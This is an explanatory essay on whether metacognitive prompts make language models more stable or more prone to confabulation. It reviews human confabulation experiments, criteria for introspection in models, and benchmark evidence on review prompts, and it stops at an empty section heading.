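# Does metacognitive prompting make language models more stable or more prone to confabulation?

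## What metacognitive prompts ask for, and what "stable" and "confabulated" mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Most users can direct it only through the text they give it, called the prompt. A metacognitive prompt instructs the model to examine, judge or describe its own reasoning or processing. The term comes from psychology, where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. For example, a student monitors her thinking when she senses that she has not understood a chapter, and controls it when she decides to read the chapter again.

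For language models the term is looser. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, found no agreed definition, and noted that many papers apply the word to any step in which a model looks over its output and revises it. With capital letters, Metacognitive Prompting is the name of one particular method by Wang and Zhao, whose five stages *Think²* (2026) lists as comprehension, judgment, evaluation, decision and confidence. Without the capitals it covers instructions as different as these:

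- "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation."
- "How confident are you in that answer, from 0 to 100, and what is your reason?"
- "Focus on any focus itself, maintaining focus on the present state ..."

The instruction to verify comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), where it was one of several given to models after they had answered reasoning questions. The request for confidence is a typical wording, not a quotation. Both are review prompts because they serve a task that exists apart from the model. The instruction to focus is a self-examination prompt because it sets no outside task and asks the model to attend to its own processing and describe it. It comes from *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), which left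 out the words "consciousness" and "you" to avoid leading the model. Self-examination prompts can be much longer. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) asked for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when a model processes the question "what are you?", and allowed the model to report nothing.

These instructions may well have different effects. A review prompt asks the model to recheck its earlier answer and hints that something could be wrong, so it can lead the model to change a right answer as easily as a wrong one. A request for confidence may add a number without changing the answer. The timing of the request can matter too. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, a 2026 paper, describes a procedure in which the model rates its confidence before solving a problem, with instructions not to solve it yet, and again afterwards, when the new score helps determine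 whether it should try again. Self-examination involves no answer to improve, and there is no answer key for checking what the model reports. Evidence that one of these prompts helps or harms is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Inside the model

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation. Qwen 2.5-32B, one of the models in Dadfar's study, has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, and the larger of the two Llama models in the same study has 80 layers. The model uses the last layer's activations to score every token it could write next. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

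Sampling temperature governs how much chance enters that pick. If token *i* has the score *z*<sub>i</sub> and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At zero, by convention, the program always takes the top token. Temperatures differ a good deal between studies. Huang and colleagues ran some models at 0 and others at 1, Berg and colleagues used 0.5, and Dadfar used 0.7 for his main experiments. A model may therefore look steadier in one paper than in another simply because it ran at a lower temperature.

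A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to read off some property. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe one trained on short first-person statements, some of which report wrongdoing ("I told my baby I hated her when she cried") and some of which do not. Training finds a direction in activation space that separates the two kinds of statement. A successful probe shows that researchers can recover the information from the activations, but it cannot show on its own whether the model uses that information when it describes itself.

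Steering changes activations where a probe only reads them. The experimenter takes a direction *d*, for instance the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here *h* is the original activation and α is the strength of the change. If the output shifts in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence on what the model writes. If α is too large, the text loses coherence. In concept injection, researchers steer the model with a vector for a known concept and then ask whether it notices anything.

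### Three kinds of stability

Output stability is how similar a model's answers are when someone asks it the same question many times independently. A researcher can measure it by asking the question in 30 separate conversations at the same temperature and counting the answers that match the most common one. If 27 match, agreement is 90%. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that has learned a common mistake can repeat it all 30 times, and a temperature of zero will produce near-complete agreement whether or not the answers are correct.

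Iteration stability concerns a single conversation in which the model repeatedly revises an answer. One measure is the edit distance between successive drafts, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one draft into the next. Dividing by the length of the longer draft makes long and short answers comparable. The measure is crude, since changing "42" to "47" takes one edit and may ruin the answer, while a harmless rewording can take hundreds. For short answers it is often better to count how many stay the same. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, now an old model, and found that after two rounds of review it still had its first answer on 74.7% of a set of school mathematics problems.

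A model can score well on output stability and badly on iteration stability. For example, it might give the same first answer in all 30 conversations but change it every time it gets a review prompt.

Internal stability is how little some chosen statistic of the activations, or of the output probabilities, varies across tokens, trials or prompts. A common choice is the size of the activation vector, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a run of *n* tokens with activations *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>n</sub>, the variance of activation size is

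$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\lVert h_t\rVert - \overline{\lVert h\rVert}\right)^2$$

where the bar marks the average over the run. Dadfar reports the square root of this quantity, the standard deviation of the norm, at one layer of each model. A low value means that the size of the activation hardly moves from token to token.

A model's activations can change while their norm stays the same, because the norm reduces thousands of numbers to one. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a norm of 5 but point in different directions. A steady norm therefore does not mean that the model is doing the same thing throughout. Another layer or statistic could give a different result for the same run, so anyone who claims that a model was "internally stable" needs to name the statistic and the layer.

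### Two kinds of confabulation

A confabulation is a fluent statement that does not come from access to the facts it describes, so a guess can be a confabulation even if it happens to be true.

Some confabulations are false claims about the world, which most writers on language models call hallucinations. For example, a user asks for a court ruling on a point of law, and the model invents a case name, a court and a date. The tone of the answer does little to help the user spot the error, since models make such errors with high certainty across many tasks, according to work that Liu and colleagues review. But anyone with access to a law library can find the error by looking up the case.

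Other confabulations concern the model itself. A model asked how it reached an answer may write that it compared two dates and ruled out the earlier one. Checking this account requires evidence about the computation, either activations or an experiment that controlled what influenced the answer, because reference sources can't confirm it. Dadfar frames his study around this difficulty, asking whether the rich language of self-examination reflects internal computation or "sophisticated confabulation". A reply can also contain one kind of confabulation without the other, as when a model gives a correct answer but invents an account of how it found it.

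Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against its accuracy or against its own probabilities, and a model can pass one check and fail the other. If a model outputs "90% sure" with many answers and only 60% of them are right, it is poorly calibrated. If it outputs "90% sure" while its probabilities are spread over several answers, it lacks what researchers call faithful calibration, a match between its stated uncertainty and the uncertainty in those probabilities.

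### People who give reasons they did not have

The idea of confabulating about oneself comes from research on people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed the psychological literature and added a series of small experiments. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and named the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and instead said that Tide was the best-known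 brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position judge which causes would be plausible and report those, rather than remembering how they decided. This explains why their mistakes were regular. Outside observers who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. People can confabulate very consistently if they share the same theory of what causes their preferences.

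Comparing people with observers also tests their self-knowledge. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then stated how much each detail had influenced them. For ratings of intelligence, the stated influences correlated 0.94 with the real ones, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the correlation for observers who had never read the file was 0.98. The participants' correlations were −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did no better or worse.

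An accurate self-report therefore doesn't prove introspection if an outsider could have produced it. Language model researchers now look for privileged access, which means that a self-report depends on internal facts that nobody could recover from the visible text. Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson listed several limits of their 1977 evidence. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs may have been one of several causes, so a student who named another was not necessarily wrong. The studies also could not show that people are never right about their own thinking. In the shop experiment, position clearly influenced the group's choices, but the experiment could not prove that it decided any one shopper's choice.

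Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph, and the participant explained the decision. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

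Most participants did not notice the swap. After the researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily, 354 swaps remained. Participants caught 46 of these (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when suspicions voiced in later interviews were included. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some of these reasons must have been invented, because they cited features that only the substituted face had. Others fitted the original choice, as when a man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her for her smile. Independent raters, who did not know which reports followed a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and false choices. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a trick.

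Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. The effect does depend on people not expecting a swap. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if their task had been to look for them.

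These experiments were done on people, so they do not show that language models confabulate. Models learn to talk about themselves very differently, and their errors may have other causes. The same method can also be used on models, with the experimenter arranging the true cause in advance, asking for an explanation and comparing the two. The human results are also a reason to be cautious about confident, detailed and consistent reports, since people gave reports with all three qualities without access to the facts.

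We need evidence on two questions about language models. The first is how metacognitive prompts affect the stability of a model's answers and internal activity, and the reliability of what it writes. The second is whether steady internal measurements while a model describes itself are a reason to believe the description.

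## The theoretical argument: why a steady state need not yield a true self-report

Suppose a model writes a long description of its own processing, and the size of its activations hardly changes while it writes. It is tempting to infer that the model has settled into some state and is describing it correctly. Written out, the inference is:

1. A statistic of the activations is steady while the model describes itself.
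2. So the internal state that the model describes is steady.
3. So the description is accurate.

The step from 1 to 2 is weak because activations can change greatly while their norm stays steady. The step from 2 to 3 is weaker still because neither premise connects the state to the words. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that training data contain many human introspective reports, which a model can imitate whatever is happening inside it. Steady activations and steady wording can also have a common cause, such as a repetitive prompt, without either depending on the other.

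### A report that never changes

Suppose an internal state is equally likely to be low, middle or high on each trial, independently of the other trials. One model always reports "middle", so its reports always match, but they are correct only one time in three. A second model always reports the state correctly, but its reports on any two trials match only one time in three, because the state is the same on both trials only that often.

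Mutual information measures how much a report *R* reveals about a state *S*, in bits:

$$I(S;R)=\sum_{s,r}p(s,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}$$

For the model that always reports "middle", *p*(*r*) is 1, so *p*(*s*, *r*) equals *p*(*s*)*p*(*r*) for every state. Their ratio is therefore 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the report conveys 0 bits. For the model that tracks the state, three combinations of state and report occur, each with probability 1/3. The product *p*(*s*)*p*(*r*) is 1/9 for each, so the ratio is always 3 and the total is log<sub>2</sub>(3), or about 1.58 bits, which is the most any report could convey about this state.

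A third model might consistently mislabel its state, reporting "middle" when the state is low, "high" when it is middle, and "low" when it is high. Every report would be false, but anyone who knew the pattern could work out the exact state from the report.

| What the model reports | Two trials agree | Reports correct | Information about the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "middle" | 100% | 33% | 0 bits |
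| The true value | 33% | 100% | 1.58 bits |
| A wrong value, by a fixed code | 33% | 0% | 1.58 bits |

If the state is steadier, at middle 90% of the time and at low and high 5% each, the fixed report of "middle" is right on 90% of trials but still conveys nothing. The perfect tracker is still always right, but it conveys only 0.57 bits because there is less to find out. If the state never leaves the middle, both models always report "middle", which is always right and conveys 0 bits. Watching them for longer would not show which one tracks its state and which repeats a phrase.

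### Changing the state to test the report

A researcher can tell the two models apart by setting the state to high and leaving the prompt unchanged. The tracker's report changes to "high", while the other model's report stays at "middle".

A correlation between a model's reports and a naturally varying internal state does not show that the reports depend on that state, because the text the model reads influences both its activations and its answers. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave small models extra training (fine-tuning) to report low-level signals such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. The reports correlated highly with the natural activations. The researchers then replaced the activation with a different value while the model ran. For signals in late layers, at words before the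 end of the text, the reports matched the new values no better than chance. The models had learned to predict the activation from other information that correlated with it.

The failure had exceptions, as the correlation with the replaced values reached 0.86 for neurons in the second layer at words close to the question. Training the models on replaced values fixed most of the problem. Tang and colleagues accept a report as faithful only if it is accurate for both natural and replaced values, since a model that succeeds only on replaced values may be detecting that something is odd.

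Interventions can also mislead. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, consider experiments that fine-tune a model to change its tolerance for risk and then ask about that tolerance. If the model reports that it likes risk, the training may have taught it the behaviour and the self-description separately. In that case, the intervention changes the report without acting through the state that the report describes.

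Concept injection looked safer to Morris and Plunkett, because a vector for text in capitals has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection. A commenter objected with a story about a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play. He writes a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the patient says yes, he sees an aardvark, though the playwright himself doesn't see one. In the same way, an injected concept might make a model more likely to mention that concept, and "yes, I notice a thought" is a convenient way to introduce it. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post acknowledging that the experiment might not avoid the problem.

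A model's self-rating can depend causally on its internal activity and still be a poor measure of the state it is meant to report, because the link may not be specific to that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and fitted a probe for each of the four states. Steering along a probe's direction moved the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32.

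### What a report needs besides accuracy

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspective awareness:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence runs inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written.
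4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that it is in the state, before or while it reports it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may write this only because it was trained to. In that case the statement is ungrounded, like the fixed report of "middle" when the state happens to be middle. A model might also reread its own strange replies and work out that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules. That does not meet the internality criterion, because anyone else could read the same replies.

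The fourth criterion requires a model to register its internal state before reporting it. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to write "love", and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would for almost any answer, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is true and has an internal cause, but it fails the criterion because the model had not registered anything about its state before finishing it. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because the push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey's concept-injection experiments used such questions and had some positive results, but he counts them as only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

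Singh and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Second-order computation means that the report must come from an internal representation about another representation, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". Taking an activation as input isn't enough, since every layer of a model does that, even when the model is judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody considers introspection.

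Their main example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of an activation exceeds a threshold. If steering reliably raises the norm above the threshold, the rule will reliably detect steering. Its output is accurate and has a direct internal cause, and an observer who saw only the prompt could not have predicted it. But nothing in the rule represents an alteration, and anything else that raised the norm enough would trigger the same output. This matters for any inference from a steady norm, because a mechanism this simple could be responsible even if a model's self-description changed whenever its norm changed.

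Singh and colleagues suggest two indirect tests for second-order computation. Researchers could find cases in which the norm is high without an intervention, or low despite one, and see whether the report follows the norm or the intervention. They could also check whether the model uses the supposed representation elsewhere, for instance to hedge an answer when there is reason to doubt it. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. A model with this capacity could therefore fail the tests because they are inadequate.

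### How strict should the definition be?

Comșa and Shanahan defend a much less demanding definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. In one of their two example conversations with Google's Gemini models, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no means of reading aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to imitation of human writers.

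In the other, the model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and concluded that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection, because the temperature influenced the sentence and the sentence influenced the report. The report would fail Lindsey's internality criterion, because the temperature influenced it through text the model had already written.

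Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. When she wakes, she looks at the thermometer and correctly says she has a fever. A causal chain connects her body to her report, but she has not introspected. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses no more computation.

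They also tested the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google, at settings from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence. The models did no better than guessing, and were no more accurate about their own sentences than about those of other models. This is a problem for the example even under the lighter definition, which requires accuracy.

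Some philosophers want an even stricter definition. *Missing the Subject* argues that introspection requires a persisting subject who can recognise a state as its own, and that current models lack one. It also objects that the lighter definition covers ordinary self-regulation in systems that clearly do not introspect.

There is still a good case for the lighter definition. On inferential accounts of self-knowledge, people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by applying a theory to what they observe. The experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed fit this view. If it is right, requiring direct inner access holds models to a standard that people may not meet either. On the functional account of the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that it can use to guide its behaviour, whether or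 not its access to them is direct. Singh and colleagues accept that inferential introspection is easier to establish, and criticise the stronger claims.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt Lindsey's four criteria but see no conflict between introspection and detecting an anomaly. They count a model's detection of a change in its own activations as introspective access if its report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. The threshold rule doesn't explain their results either, since random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors did not let the models locate the change.

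This disagreement matters a great deal for whether a model can be said to introspect, but much less for whether steady activations imply a true self-report. Comșa and Shanahan's definition also requires the report to be accurate and causally linked to the state, and steady activations don't show either.

### How steadiness can help

A steady state is easier to report than a drifting one if the state already has a causal effect on the report. Suppose the model can read the state at each token, with a random error of variance σ². If the state stays constant over *n* tokens and the errors are independent, averaging the readings cuts the error variance to σ²/*n*. If the state drifts, the average mixes old values with new ones.

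A steady state is also less likely to change when the model is asked about it. Martorell and Bianchi found that probe readings at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50 when no rating question came between them. The correlation between the reading just after a rating question and the reading at the same point when the conversation continued without one was only 0.12. A question about the length of the previous reply disrupted the state almost as much, with a correlation of 0.15. The ratings matched the state after the question much more closely than the state before it, but researchers usually want to know about the state before.

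Lasting traits may be easier to report for the same reason. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of a flat. The training examples never stated the weights. When asked, the models gave weights that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the ones that drove their choices. This is good evidence that models can report true things about themselves that they never read. It does not show that they were monitoring their decisions, because the training may also have stored a fact about their preferences, which they could repeat without consulting the process that makes their choices.

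Steadiness directly supports repeatability, meaning that another measurement under the same conditions will probably give a similar result. Knowing that a state is fixed can also expose errors in reports about it. If 18 of 30 independent reports give the same value and the other 12 give different ones, at most 60% of the reports can be right. Even if all 30 agreed, that would not show that they were true.

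## Tests of review prompts on tasks with known answers

A model's answers are easier to check than its descriptions of itself, because many tasks come with an answer key. Researchers give a model the same questions with and without a review prompt and count how many final answers match the key. The usual comparison is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step but not to review its reasoning.

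### Metacognitive Prompting on one question

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, designed their five stages for tasks that depend on understanding a text, because earlier prompting methods had mostly targeted arithmetic and logic. In their worked example, the model must decide whether two questions from the website Quora are paraphrases: "What are the most beautiful beaches in the world?" and "What is the most beautiful beach?" One prompt lists all five stages, and the model goes through them in a single reply:

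1. Comprehension: the model clarifies what the questions mean. It wrote that both ask about the most beautiful beaches in the world.
2. Preliminary judgment: the model makes a first assessment of their similarity. It noted that one question refers to several beaches and the other to a single beach.
3. Critical evaluation: the model assesses this analysis and, if unsure, tries again. It now wrote that the questions were essentially similar and therefore paraphrases.
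4. Decision: the model confirms its answer and gives reasons. It answered "paraphrase", because both questions seek the same type of information.
5. Confidence: the model rates its confidence from 0 to 100% and explains the rating. It gave 95% and put its "change of judgment" down to the reassessment.

That last explanation doesn't quite fit the rest of the reply. At the second stage, the model had noted a difference between the questions but had given no verdict to change later.

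The single reply also makes reversals hard to interpret. The model has already seen the instruction to criticise its preliminary judgment when it writes that judgment, so the judgment may differ from its answer to a plain question. A reversal may therefore not correct a mistake the model would have made when asked plainly.

### The gains and how firm they are

Wang and Zhao tested Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old, on 600 random examples from each of ten datasets covering general English, biomedicine and law. Metacognitive prompting raised average accuracy across the four models when the prompt had no worked examples, from 85.9% with chain-of-thought to 87.3% on the Quora pairs, and from 67.1% to 70.9% on inferences from clinical notes. The largest gains came on legal texts. When the models labelled EU laws by subject, the average F1 score, which penalises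 both wrong labels and missed ones, rose from 29.9 to 35.6.

Averaged over all ten datasets, the improvement over chain-of-thought was between 4.8% and 6.4%, depending on the model. These percentages are relative, so Llama 2's rise from 25.6 to 32.5 on the EU laws counts as a 27% improvement, although it is only 6.9 points.

Some of the smaller gains could be noise. GPT-4 improved by one point on the Quora pairs, or six questions out of 600. Wang and Zhao also report the best result from several runs, which tends to inflate scores and favours whichever method varies more from run to run.

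Their confidence analysis is less encouraging than they suggest. They counted any rating above 75% as high confidence and pooled the results over all models and datasets:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 55.6% | 32.5% |
| Low confidence | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Wang and Zhao conclude that the method typically gives an accurate picture of its own performance. But the models expressed high confidence in 88% of their answers, and only 63% of those were correct, compared with 61% of all answers. Of the wrong answers, 83% came with high confidence. Low confidence was rare but a somewhat better signal, since 57% of the answers given with low confidence were wrong.

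### When review spoils a correct answer

Wang and Zhao went through the wrong answers by hand and found two main kinds of error that they associated with the method. They classed 68.3% of these errors as overthinking, in which the model makes a simple task too complicated, and 31.7% as overcorrection, in which the reassessment moves too far from an accurate first interpretation. Overthinking was most noticeable on easy tasks such as the Quora pairs. Overcorrection appeared mostly on tasks that depended on a fine distinction, such as whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

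In their example of overthinking, the model compared "excite" in "Excite the neurons" with its use in a sentence about fireworks that excited a crowd. It correctly judged the meanings different, but then reasoned that both involve triggering a reaction, changed its answer and gave its confidence as 90%. In their example of overcorrection, the model correctly separated the "easiness" of a deed from an "easiness" between two people, then decided that both referred to emotional states. The two examples are so alike that readers probably shouldn't rely much on the distinction between the categories.

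Whether review helps overall depends on how many errors it fixes and how many it introduces. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct before review, *f* the share of wrong answers that review fixes, and *b* the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy after review is then

$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab$$

Suppose review fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 12 points and loses 3, ending at 69%. If it starts at 90%, it gains 3 points and loses 4.5, ending at 88.5%. The same prompt can help on a hard task and do harm on an easy one, even if the model is equally good at spotting mistakes on both. The gains Wang and Zhao reported were largest on some of the hardest datasets, which fits this pattern, but they did not report how many answers changed in each direction.

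### Extra tokens and extra hints

A prompt that makes a model write more may raise accuracy even if the model doesn't use the extra text to review anything. The model repeats its calculation for every token, so a 300-token reply involves 60 times as many steps as a five-token reply, and each new token can draw on the earlier ones.

A fair test would compare the review prompt with another prompt that produces equally long replies, such as one that asks the model to solve the problem again from scratch. Researchers could also give both methods the same total number of tokens, sampling several answers from the method with shorter replies and taking a majority vote.

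Wang and Zhao had no length-matched control. The closest they came was comparing Metacognitive Prompting with the majority answer from ten separate chain-of-thought replies. Those ten replies probably took more computation than one five-stage reply, yet Metacognitive Prompting scored higher in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, with average relative gains of 2.2% to 3.5%. This is their best evidence that total computation does not fully explain the method's advantage. The comparison does not show whether one long reply of another kind would have done as well, because the ten short replies could not build on one another.

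Review prompts often also contain hints about the task. On the word-meaning task, the first stage is to work out what the target word means in both sentences, which would be good advice even in a prompt with no mention of review.

Removing the review step and leaving the rest in place helps to separate these causes. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MP*, did this with a different method, also called metacognitive prompting, for riddles and brain-teasers. Their prompt first supplies a strategy, such as looking out for puns. The model then identifies the wordplay and chooses an answer, and a final call asks it to reflect on its earlier reasoning and answer again. With GPT-3.5, the accuracies were:

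| | Sentence puzzles | Word puzzles | BiRdQA riddles | RiddleSense riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 68.3% | 78.5% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| Strategy and first answer only | 72.5% | 86.5% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| With reflection added | 73.3% | 88.5% | 80.9% | 81.5% |

On three of the four sets, more than half of the gain over chain-of-thought came before the model reflected. Reflection contributed about two-thirds of the gain on RiddleSense, but that gain was only 2.7 points. It added very little on the sentence and word puzzles. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 120 sentence puzzles and 96 word puzzles, which would mean reflection added one correct answer on the sentence puzzles and two on the word puzzles. Reflection also required another call to the model, and Bai and colleagues did not compare it with a different use of the same computation. They too found cases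 in which the model overthought the options and rejected an answer it had already got right.

### Planning, monitoring and evaluation

*Think²*, from February 2026, raises the possibility that earlier gains on language-understanding tasks reflect wordiness rather than better regulation of reasoning. Its method uses psychologist Ann Brown's theory, which divides the regulation of thinking into planning, monitoring and evaluation. For a programming problem, the prompt has the model restate the task and outline a plan, track its reasoning and look for errors as it works, and then review the code against the supplied tests.

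The study compared this prompt with a direct request, chain-of-thought and Wang and Zhao's five stages. It used two models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3-8B, which has no special training in reasoning, and Qwen3-8B, which writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. The table shows each review prompt's gain or loss relative to chain-of-thought, in percentage points.

| Task | Llama, five stages | Llama, Brown's cycle | Qwen, five stages | Qwen, Brown's cycle |
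|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −3.7 | −8.4 | −2.5 | +0.8 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | −22.2 | −20.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | −1.9 | −3.3 | −12.2 | −5.9 |
| Questions that invite false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | −0.6 | +1.3 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| Finding and correcting errors (CorrectBench) | −0.2 | −6.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

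For Llama, Wang and Zhao's stages never beat chain-of-thought, and Brown's cycle beat it only on two tasks, by small margins. *Think²* suggests that the structure distracts a small model from the problem. This is plausible for school mathematics, where the direct request scored 80.7% and Brown's cycle 69.6%. It is a poor explanation for the large losses in predicting a program's output. The direct request has no phases, yet it also scored low on that task, at 5.3%, and only chain-of-thought did much better, at 25.6%.

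Some of the paper's gains are too small to support the conclusions it draws from them. It presents Llama's 51.2% on TruthfulQA as evidence that explicit metacognition can reduce hallucinations, but chain-of-thought scored 49.8%, and the paper reports no error bars.

All the prompts had the same limit of 2,048 new tokens, but replies could still differ in length, and *Think²* does not report how long they were. The limit may also have disadvantaged the longer formats. Qwen solved only about 5% of the competition problems with any prompt, possibly because it often ran out of tokens.

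In the final part of the study, the model first decided, in at most 60 tokens, whether a question needed Brown's cycle or only a direct answer. This raised Qwen's score on predicting program output from 55.9% to 57.9%. But it lowered Llama's score on CorrectBench from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because short questions looked easy even when they contained a subtle error.

### Counting the corrections

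*Think²* reports a threefold increase in successful self-correction, which is its strongest claim. Volunteers compared 580 pairs of Qwen's replies to CorrectBench and school mathematics questions without being told which prompt produced each reply. They also recorded whether each reply acknowledged an error, identified it and fixed it.

The volunteers found an initial error in 24 replies produced with Brown's cycle. The model correctly diagnosed 14 of these errors and improved 12 of the answers (50%). With the other prompts, the volunteers found an initial error in 43 replies, and the model correctly diagnosed 12 of the errors and improved 7 of the answers (16%).

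Much of this threefold difference comes from the direct request, which accounted for 20 of the 43 errors and only one improvement. Chain-of-thought, a better comparison, improved 3 of 12. The gap between 12 of 24 and 3 of 12 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.28). The human evaluation also had no group labelled Metacognitive Prompting, so it cannot show whether Brown's theory is a better basis for correcting errors than Wang and Zhao's stages.

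The volunteers preferred Brown's cycle in 84% of the decided comparisons for both trustworthiness and self-awareness. They could not see the prompt's name, but a reply with a visible monitoring phase almost inevitably looks more self-aware. Their preference is therefore good evidence of how readers respond to such replies but poor evidence of what, if anything, the model was monitoring.

### Causal questions

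Review can only help if the model has the knowledge to recognise its mistake. Ohtani, Sakurai and Oyama (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Metacognitive Prompting in Causal Inference Using Large Language Models*, tested this kind of prompt on problems about necessary and sufficient causes. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, because a fire also needs fuel and heat. They found the prompt "not necessarily effective". When the prompt included several similar problems with correct answers, models could solve some problems that they could not solve at all with metacognitive prompting.

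One explanation is that a model with the wrong idea of a "sufficient cause" will apply it again when it checks its answer, while worked examples can supply the right idea. The abstract gives no scores and mentions no control for length, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that gains on one kind of task will carry over to another.

Asking a model to check can also reduce errors by leading it to make fewer claims. Igarashi and Ichikawa (2026), in *因果推論におけるLLMの構造的迎合の定量化とプロンプトによる抑制*, gave models causal diagrams, some of them wrong, and measured how far the models' explanations went along with the wrong ones. Models told to verify the diagram deferred to it less, but they also made fewer claims on average. They were checking the user's material rather than their own answers, but the same trade-off could affect any review prompt that is scored by counting false statements but not omissions.

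### Models that already review their work

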